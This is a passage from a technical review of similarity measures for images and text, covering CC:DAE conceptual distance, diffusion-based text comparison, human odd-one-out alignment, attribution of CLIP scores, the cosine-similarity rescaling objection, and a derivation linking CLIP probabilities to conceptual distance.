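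CC:DAE clearly beats the contrastive models on three of the seven tasks and trails the best of them by only 0.1 points on a fourth, added attributes. It also beats trajectories on all seven, so the rest of the curve does seem to help here.

The two swap tasks come closest to testing binding, the weak point of contrastive models. CC:DAE beats these models on both tasks, but scoring each caption by its probability under LLaVA, given the image, works even better. The advantage on swaps therefore comes from the captioner, and the conceptual distance loses part of it. This is probably because a sampled ten-token description seldom mentions both objects with their attributes, whereas the probability of the full caption depends on every word in it.

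Plain likelihood fails elsewhere, notably on added objects, where it does worse than guessing. The true caption in this task is the shorter one, which total probability would normally favour, so the low score suggests that likelihood was averaged over tokens, though the paper doesn't specify this. Contrastive models have also caught up with CC:DAE on swaps. Miranda and colleagues measured 76.8% for the smaller Perception Encoder, while CC:DAE's two swap scores average 76.2%.

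### Comparing texts by the pictures they evoke

To compare two texts through images, one could generate a picture from each and compare the results, but two pictures of the same thing can differ in countless irrelevant ways. Liu and Soatto instead compare how the two texts, $y_1$ and $y_2$, would change the same picture $x_t$ at each step as Stable Diffusion removes noise from it. The distance is the average squared difference:

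$$d(y_1, y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s(x_t, t \mid y_1) - s(x_t, t \mid y_2)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $s$ is the model's proposed direction of change at step $t$. Half of the pictures come from runs guided by $y_1$ and half from runs guided by $y_2$.

The formula comes from treating each text as defining a random process that turns noise into images. The two processes have the same random noise and differ only in their average direction at each step. Girsanov's theorem then expresses the KL divergence between them as an average of the squared differences in direction, with a weight for each step. Liu and Soatto add the KL divergences taken in both orders but set all the weights to 1 for simplicity, so they compute a reweighted version of the Jeffreys divergence.

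On the same seven sentence collections, the method averages 65.4, level with LLaMA-13B's trajectories. Comparing the finished pictures directly gives 51.3, while using only the first step gives 53.0 and only the last gives 56.9, so most of the benefit comes from comparing the texts throughout the process. Using pictures from only one of the two texts gives 64.0. The number of steps matters little, as the score on STS-B stayed between 68.9 and 70.3 from 5 to 50 steps.

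However, the pictures don't improve on the text encoder. This version of Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and cosine similarity between CLIP's text embeddings scores 67.0 on average. On single words, the diffusion model does worse than the encoder by a larger margin. The table compares the two on RG65, a collection of noun pairs, and three parts of SimLex-999.

| | RG65 | SimLex nouns | SimLex adjectives | SimLex verbs |
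|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 77.5 | 42.8 | 40.6 | 10.3 |
| Diffusion model | 60.2 | 30.0 | 34.0 | −14.3 |

Liu and Soatto conclude that image generation largely preserves relations between nouns at the expense of adjectives and verbs. The table supports this for verbs, whose correlation turns negative, but not for adjectives, whose correlation falls less than that of nouns. Liu and Soatto also note that some words, such as "imaginary numbers" and "conscience", have no obvious picture. They present the method as a way to examine what an image generator has learned, not as a better general measure of similarity, and the results suit that purpose.

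### Choosing the odd one out

Researchers now often test similarity with a choice instead of a rating. A person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) describes the largest collection, which has about 4.58 million such choices covering the 1,854 kinds of object in the THINGS photograph set. A model's choice is the image left out of the pair with the highest cosine similarity. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time, and because people often disagree, even an ideal model could match only about two-thirds of their choices.

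Ordinary embeddings do poorly on this test. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger ImageNet models classified images more accurately but did not consistently agree more with people, while a linear transformation fitted to human choices greatly improved agreement. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fitted such a transformation to one large model, used the transformed model to label many new triplets of ImageNet images, and fine-tuned other models on those labels.

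In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether putting the comparison into words helps. They gave 453,642 triplets to Qwen3-VL, a family of chatbots that accept images, and asked it either to answer at once or to reason in writing first. They also fine-tuned it on written reasons derived from the human choices. The table shows how often the models agreed with people on THINGS. The two studies used different test splits and estimated the ceiling at 66.7% and 68.7%, so small differences between their results mean little.

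| | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| SigLIP, cosine similarity | 43.2% |
| SigLIP, linear transformation | 61.5% |
| SigLIP, fine-tuned | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, immediate answer | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, written reasoning | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned on reasons | 57.0% |

Reasoning in writing before answering raised agreement with human choices by 12 to 18 points across three sizes of Qwen3-VL. This is encouraging for description-based measures, although some of the gain may come from the extra computation that writing allows. An earlier analysis had reduced the human choices to 66 properties, such as "metallic". But when E and colleagues told the smallest model which property had probably mattered most in each triplet, its agreement fell from 53.4% to 49.0%.

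SigLIP's plain cosine similarity agrees poorly with human judgement, as Achille and colleagues say of contrastive models, which supports the case for descriptions. But a linear transformation of its embedding gives better agreement than any version of Qwen3-VL in the table, which weakens that case. It suggests that the embedding already contains most of the information and mainly weights it differently from people. The transformation has to be learned from human choices, which CC:DAE doesn't require.

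Stronger chatbots agree more closely with people. Muttenthaler and colleagues also collected choices from 473 people at different levels of detail. On triplets from three unrelated categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, agreed with the majority choice 61.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for SigLIP. The fine-tuned SigLIP reached 68.5%. This is higher than the 61.9% agreement among people, which is possible because the majority choice is easier to predict than an individual's.

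None of these studies tested CC:DAE. Its published scores come from 2023 models and from ratings on which simpler methods already did fairly well, so it is unclear how well it would do on odd-one-out choices with a current captioner.

### When people disagree

A low score can also mean that the question has no clear answer. In *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026), 115 people saw two pairs of words or pictures at a time and chose the more similar pair. Seven text-embedding models matched their choices 57% to 69% of the time. CLIP and similar models matched them 52% to 57% of the time overall, with their best results on pairs of images (59% to 64%) and their worst on pairs of words. But when exactly two people judged the same comparison, they agreed only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

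The researchers paired the words at random, which probably explains much of the disagreement, since few people have a firm view on which of two unrelated pairs is more alike. Comparisons of pictures with words also received fewer than two judgements each on average, compared with about ten for words alone or pictures alone, so the 53% figure probably mainly reflects the mixed comparisons. Even where eleven or more people judged the same comparison, a typical split was about 72 to 28, whereas random answers would give about 65 to 35. Scores on such data can't show much about how well any measure matches human judgement.

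Context accounts for some disagreement, as Goodman and Tversky argued. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context groups the two vehicles, but people who see a picture of a deer beside them pick the canoe as the odd one out, because the other two pictures contain animals. They trained a model in which the context image changes how much each direction in the embedding space counts. With SigLIP embeddings, agreement rose from 47.1% for plain cosine similarity to 58.2% after training without context and 68.2% with it.

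This probably overstates how much context changes similarity. In the original task, people chose the two images most like a central one. Born and colleagues turned each choice into triplets by adding an image the person hadn't chosen and labelling it the odd one out. The context image was part of the question, so a model that wasn't given it had to guess what people were comparing the images with. A prompt for CC:DAE can also specify the context, but Achille and colleagues illustrate this with three pictures and don't test it against human ratings.

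### What descriptions leave out

Some visual similarities are hard to put into words. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't efficiently describe similarities in visual arrangement. This is a serious limitation for a measure motivated by copyright, because arrangement was part of what made the two Manhattan posters similar in the Steinberg case. The paper doesn't report a conceptual distance for those posters.

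Comparing captions can also rank pairs of images differently from comparing the images themselves. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) gives the example of two photographs with a cosine similarity of 0.96 whose captions score only 0.44, and another two that score −0.06 although their captions score 0.97. People wrote the captions, and the five for each photograph were averaged, so a bad captioner doesn't explain the mismatch. The examples don't show which ranking people would prefer, but *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), which collects human judgements about one named visual aspect at a time, reports that neither captions nor the outputs of vision-language models reliably contain the fine differences that people notice.

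Captions can be wrong as well as incomplete. LLaVA invents details in long descriptions, which makes the detailed end of the curve less trustworthy. Newer captioners are more accurate, at least when their captions are short. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) had five recent models describe photographs in at most two sentences. A manual check found the captions mostly correct, with some small errors such as a wrong number of objects. CC:DAE does not check whether descriptions are true. If the captioner assigns a high probability to the same invented detail for two images, they will seem more alike, and if it does so for only one, they will seem less alike.

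The result also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. The trajectory method averages 49.3 on the sentence collections with GPT-2 and 65.7 with Falcon-7B, a far larger difference than the two points that separate it from CC:DAE. Achille and colleagues see relying on a model as an advantage because its biases are easier to measure and adjust than those of a judge or jury, but someone still has to do this for each new captioner.

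Finally, description-based measures require a lot of computation. With 20 captions per image, comparing 1,000 images with one another takes 20,000 captions, and CC:DAE must then score each caption against the 999 other images, about 20 million times in all. An embedding model processes each image once, then compares the embeddings with dot products. Liu and Soatto's method needs about two seconds per pair of texts on one graphics card, even with a single run per pair, so comparing 1,000 texts with one another would take more than 11 days.

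A simpler method is to ask a chatbot to rate similarity directly. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) had models rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. GPT-4o gave too many low ratings, so the study also tried a prompt stating that most ratings should be near the middle of the scale. Both prompts told the model to give only a number, so a person who disagrees with a rating has no reasoning to examine.

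## How does linear concept structure bear on similarity?

If embeddings are sums of concept vectors, a similarity score splits into one part for each factor. For an image embedding $v$ and the caption embedding $u_z$ of a combination $z$,

$$v \cdot u_z = v \cdot u_0 + v \cdot u_{z_1} + \ldots + v \cdot u_{z_k} + v \cdot r_z$$

where $r_z$ is the residual, which is zero for decomposable embeddings. In the earlier example with vectors of two numbers, the image (0.3, 0.5) scored 2.7 with "red car". The mean contributes 1.1 of this, "red" 1.1, "car" 1.0 and the residual −0.5.

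Comparing two images takes one more assumption. If image embeddings are decomposable, the vectors for everything the images share cancel in $v_1 - v_2$, which leaves one step $s_i$ for each factor in which they differ. If the steps for different factors are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2 = \sum_{i \,\text{differs}} \lVert s_i \rVert^2$$

For vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity is 1 minus half this sum. Suppose a change of colour contributes 0.1 and a change from car to house contributes 0.5. The similarity is then 0.95 for a red and a blue car, 0.75 for a red car and a red house, and 0.70 for a red car and a blue house. If the two steps had a cosine of 0.1, about the average size that Uselis and colleagues measured between vectors of different factors, the last similarity would be 0.68.

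Embeddings that are exact sums and have length 1 must have these right angles. The embeddings for the four combinations of two colours and two objects would form a parallelogram with its corners on the sphere. Those corners would also lie on a circle, and a parallelogram whose corners lie on a circle must be a rectangle. CLIP's concept vectors may therefore be nearly orthogonal partly because its embeddings are rescaled, and not only because generalisation requires it.

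Ordinary photographs aren't arranged in a grid of factors, so other methods look for the parts in the embeddings themselves. Any dot product is a sum of coordinate products, but the individual coordinates usually have no clear meaning. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) transform the embeddings to axes that are easier to interpret, then treat each coordinate product as the meaning two embeddings share along that axis.

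Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, use the units of a sparse autoencoder as concepts. To measure a concept's contribution to the similarity of two images, they remove it from each image's embedding in turn and add the two drops in similarity. Suppose one photograph is "red 0.6, car 0.8" and another is "red 0.6, house 0.8", with concept vectors of length 1 at right angles. Their dot product and cosine similarity are both 0.36. With the dot product, "red" contributes 0.72 and the other concepts nothing, so the contributions add up to twice the similarity. With cosine similarity, "car" and "house" contribute −0.24 each, because removing either makes the photographs more similar.

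A linear regression on such contributions predicted the similarity of new pairs with an average $R^2$ above 0.87. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with a dot product the contributions must add up to twice the score whenever the autoencoder reconstructs the embeddings well, whether or not its units mean anything. In a more informative test on collages of four small pictures, removing from one collage the concepts it shared with another lowered their cosine similarity in 91% to 95% of pairs.

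### Dividing a score among words and regions

One can also divide a CLIP score among the words of the caption and the patches of the image. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from

$$(v - v_{\text{black}}) \cdot (u - u_{\text{blank}})$$

where the reference inputs are a black image and a caption of padding tokens. They follow each embedding as its input changes gradually from the reference to the real one, and credit every patch and every word with its share of the change. The dot product of a patch's share with a word's share is the contribution of that pair. These contributions add up to the expression above, apart from numerical error.

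The contributions add up to the score itself only if the reference inputs score close to zero, which isn't guaranteed. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) splits image-text scores along a chosen direction, such as that of the modality gap, and one of the resulting terms is the same for every image and caption. Subtracting the references should remove most of this constant, so the contributions explain differences between pairs' scores better than they explain a score's absolute level.

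For objects mentioned in a COCO caption, the patch with the largest contribution to the similarity score lay inside the object's box 79% of the time with OpenAI's CLIP, compared with 55% for the best rival method. In images with two different objects, the contribution from a word paired with its own object was positive in 97% of cases, and the contribution from a word paired with the other object was negative in 66%. A mismatch therefore often lowers CLIP's score for a caption. About half of the worst failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where the same objects usually occur together. Moeller and colleagues caution that they divide the score among hidden vectors near the end of each encoder, where the vector for each patch or word already contains information from the others.

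In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) treat the model as a black box. They hide random sets of words and patches, record the similarity score each time, and fit a formula with one term for every visible word or patch and one for every visible pair. Because CLIP encodes images and texts separately, 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions give a million scores. In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word fragment "doll" and an image patch that read "dollar".

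They also joined four pictures into one and measured how much of each explanation had the right sign, meaning positive between a word and its own picture and negative elsewhere. Methods that score words and patches only individually can show that a region matters but not which word it matters for. With four objects named in the caption, these methods scored between 0.28 and 0.37, where a random explanation gets 0.25. Their own method scored up to 0.86 and that of Moeller and colleagues 0.92.

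The choice of text units also affects the result. A medical version of CLIP splits "saddle embolus" into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) first group such fragments into phrases. This reduces more than 70 variables to fewer than 15 for long captions and makes the fitted formula more reliable. But an explanation that treats "the right kidney" as a single unit can't show whether "right" made any difference.

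*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) suggests that CLIP matches a phrase largely word by word. An added word's own score predicted the phrase's score fairly well when the word fitted the image ($R^2$ = 0.61), but poorly when it didn't (0.11). The second result is hard to reconcile with the words' contributions simply adding up. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) splits a caption's vector into a part that is linear in its concepts and a remainder that reflects words such as "not" and "and". These words have little effect on how CLIP ranks images, so an image may still score higher for "no dog" because it shows a dog.

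### The objection to cosine similarity

All these scores compare an image with a text. Using the same embeddings to compare two images raises a problem, because many different sets of image similarities are compatible with the same image-text scores. Take any invertible matrix $T$, replace every text vector $u$ by $Tu$ and every image vector $v$ by $T^{-\top}v$, the inverse transpose of $T$ times $v$. Then

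$$(Tu)\cdot(T^{-\top}v) = u^\top T^\top T^{-\top} v = u \cdot v$$

A linear change to the image vectors, with a compensating change to the text vectors, keeps every image-text score the same but generally changes the similarity of two images. Suppose the first coordinate represents object type and the second colour, with a red car at (1, 1) and a blue car at (1, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0. Tripling the first coordinate of every image, and dividing that of every text by three, raises it to 0.8. Doing this to the second coordinate instead lowers it to −0.8. After any such change, composite concept vectors are still sums of their parts, but vectors that were at right angles may no longer be.

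Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found this problem in recommender systems, where the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts whether the user will want the item. Under one common training objective, any rescaling of the coordinates gives an equally good solution. In an extreme case, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of zero. Under a second objective, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosine similarity. The proofs cover only linear models, but Steck et al. expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

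CLIP is better protected because it rescales its vectors to length 1 during training. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, argues that this removes the freedom to stretch coordinates altogether, since stretching one would push vectors off the sphere. However, the published proof covers only stretching individual coordinates, and stretching one while shrinking another can keep every vector at length 1. For example, if both coordinates of every vector are $\pm 1/\sqrt{2}$, multiplying the squares of the first coordinates by 1.5 and those of the second by 0.5 leaves every length at 1.

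The conclusion holds if the vectors are varied enough. A transformation $T$ keeps every text vector $u$ at length 1 only if $u^\top(T^\top T - I)u = 0$ for each $u$. A symmetric $768 \times 768$ matrix has 295,296 independent entries, so 295,296 sufficiently varied captions force $T^\top T = I$. $T$ must then be a rotation or reflection, which preserves every similarity. CLIP trained on 400 million captions, so its similarities are probably not arbitrary in the sense of Steck and colleagues.

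Even a unique answer can match human judgments of similarity poorly. CLIP's loss never compares two images, and it doesn't require colour and object type to have the same weight as they do in people's judgments. This is probably why the linear transformation that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to human choices improved SigLIP's agreement with people so much.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends quantities that stay the same under invertible linear changes. One remedy that Steck and colleagues propose, comparing items by the model's predictions instead of their embeddings, has this property. For CLIP, this would mean comparing two images by their scores with many captions, which is close to what conceptual distance does.

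### From embeddings to conceptual distance

The following derivation is this report's own. It combines the probabilities that Trager and colleagues use for CLIP with the conceptual distance of Achille and colleagues, which measures how much worse each image fits the other's best descriptions than its own. Let $u_h$ be the embedding of description $h$, with the temperature absorbed as before. CLIP's probability for an image given a description is

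$$p(x|h) = \frac{\exp(u_h \cdot v_x)}{Z_h}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ell(x|h) = -u_h \cdot v_x + \log Z_h$$

where $Z_h$ is the sum of $\exp(u_h \cdot v_{x'})$ over all images $x'$ in the collection. (These are natural logarithms, so dividing a loss by 0.69 converts it to bits.) Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the average text embeddings under the two images' best distributions of descriptions, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Putting the losses into the definition of the distance gives

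$$d = \tfrac12\big(-m_2 \cdot v_1 + m_1 \cdot v_1 - m_1 \cdot v_2 + m_2 \cdot v_2\big) = \tfrac12\,(m_1 - m_2)\cdot(v_1 - v_2)$$

The $\log Z_h$ terms cancel because each distribution appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Two images are far apart if they differ in the same direction as their descriptions do.

Unlike cosine similarity, this distance doesn't depend on $T$. The best descriptions depend only on image-text scores, which $T$ doesn't change, and the product of the two differences is unchanged for the same reason.

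For small λ, the number that controls how strongly the fit to an image affects the choice of descriptions, one can write the distance in terms of the images alone. The best distribution is proportional to $p_{\text{code}}(h)\,p(x|h)^\lambda$, so to first order in λ

$$m_i \approx \bar u + \lambda\,(\Sigma v_i - c)$$

Here $\bar u$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the description embeddings under $p_{\text{code}}$, and $c$ is their covariance with $\log Z_h$. If λ is the same for both images, $\bar u$ and $c$ cancel, and

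$$d \approx \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(v_1 - v_2)^\top \Sigma\,(v_1 - v_2)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ weights each direction in proportion to how much descriptions vary along it, which cosine similarity doesn't do. A visual detail that no description mentions therefore has no effect on the distance. In the example of the red and blue cars, tripling the images' colour coordinate triples their difference, but it also divides the spread of the texts' colour coordinate by three, so the distance doesn't change.

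The product with $\Sigma$ is also the variance, over descriptions, of the difference between a description's scores with the two images. This form doesn't need embeddings, so the approximation also applies to the earlier Ferrari and Fiat example. At λ = 0.5 it gives 3.1 bits, close to the exact 2.87. At λ = 1 it gives 6.2 bits instead of 4.67, so λ has to be quite small for the approximation to be accurate. With CLIP, λ has to be smaller still, because CLIP's low temperature turns small differences in cosine similarity into large differences in loss.

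### One term per factor

If the description embeddings are decomposable and their factors are independent under $p_{\text{code}}$, then $\Sigma$ is the sum of one covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ per factor, and the distance splits accordingly:

$$d \approx \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (v_1 - v_2)^\top \Sigma_i\,(v_1 - v_2)$$

No term can be negative, and the split doesn't require orthogonality. If changing one factor of an image, such as its object, also doesn't affect its scores with the vectors for other factors, such as colour, then only the factors in which the images differ contribute. This condition is the alignment between image and text factors that Trager, Achille and colleagues describe in their work on interaction terms, and it doesn't depend on $T$ either.

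In the small grid of cars and houses, the sums are not exact. The scores of "red car", "red house", "blue car" and "blue house" with the image (0.3, 0.5) exceed their scores with the image (0.3, −0.5) by 3, 1, 3 and −3. If the four captions are equally likely, the variance of these differences is 6, so the distance is about 3λ. Colour accounts for 1 of the 6, object for 4 and the residual for 1, so leaving out the residual would understate the distance.

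Independence under $p_{\text{code}}$ applies to descriptions before an image is seen, so it differs from the conditional independence that makes CLIP's captions additive. For example, "red" and "fire engine" often occur together in descriptions, and such correlations add terms that don't belong to any single factor.

### What the derivation leaves out

CC:DAE, the published method, takes its probabilities from the captioner LLaVA instead of CLIP. LLaVA receives a vector for each patch of the image and produces a caption word by word, so a single dot product may not reproduce its probabilities. CC:DAE also compares images at equal complexity, which generally requires a different λ for each image. In that case $\bar u$ may still cancel, but $c$ does not. The formulas therefore describe a version of conceptual distance built on CLIP, and how closely the published version follows them would have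 to be tested.

Real embeddings are also only partly decomposable, and the terms for individual factors can't separate two scenes that differ only in binding. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) describes this difficulty for texts. An encoder should treat "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue sphere and a red cube" alike but keep "a blue cube and a red sphere" apart, although all three captions contain the same words. The formula for $d$ contains the same kind of product that Koishigarina and colleagues found unreliable for swaps. A distance computed with a captioner should handle swaps better.

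A complete grid such as PUG-Animal would allow a direct test. One could write a caption for every combination of animal, setting, size and texture, then compute the distances between many pairs of pictures, once with CLIP's probabilities and once with a captioner's. Both calculations would use the same captions, $p_{\text{code}}$ and small λ. If the link holds for captioners, the two sets of distances should rank the pairs similarly, and the CLIP formula should predict the captioner's distances better than cosine similarity does. The distance between pictures that differ in both animal and setting should be close to the sum of the distances for each change alone. If nearly all the captions in $p_{\text{code}}$ named the same setting, the contribution of setting should shrink, while that of animal should stay almost the same.

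A second test would use human judgements from the odd-one-out task. One could estimate $\Sigma$ from a large collection of ordinary captions and use it to weight SigLIP's image embeddings. If the variation in what people write reflects what they find important, agreement with human choices should rise above the 43.2% of plain cosine similarity, without training on those choices. Comparing the result with the 61.5% that the fitted transformation achieved would show how much of the possible improvement this weighting captures.
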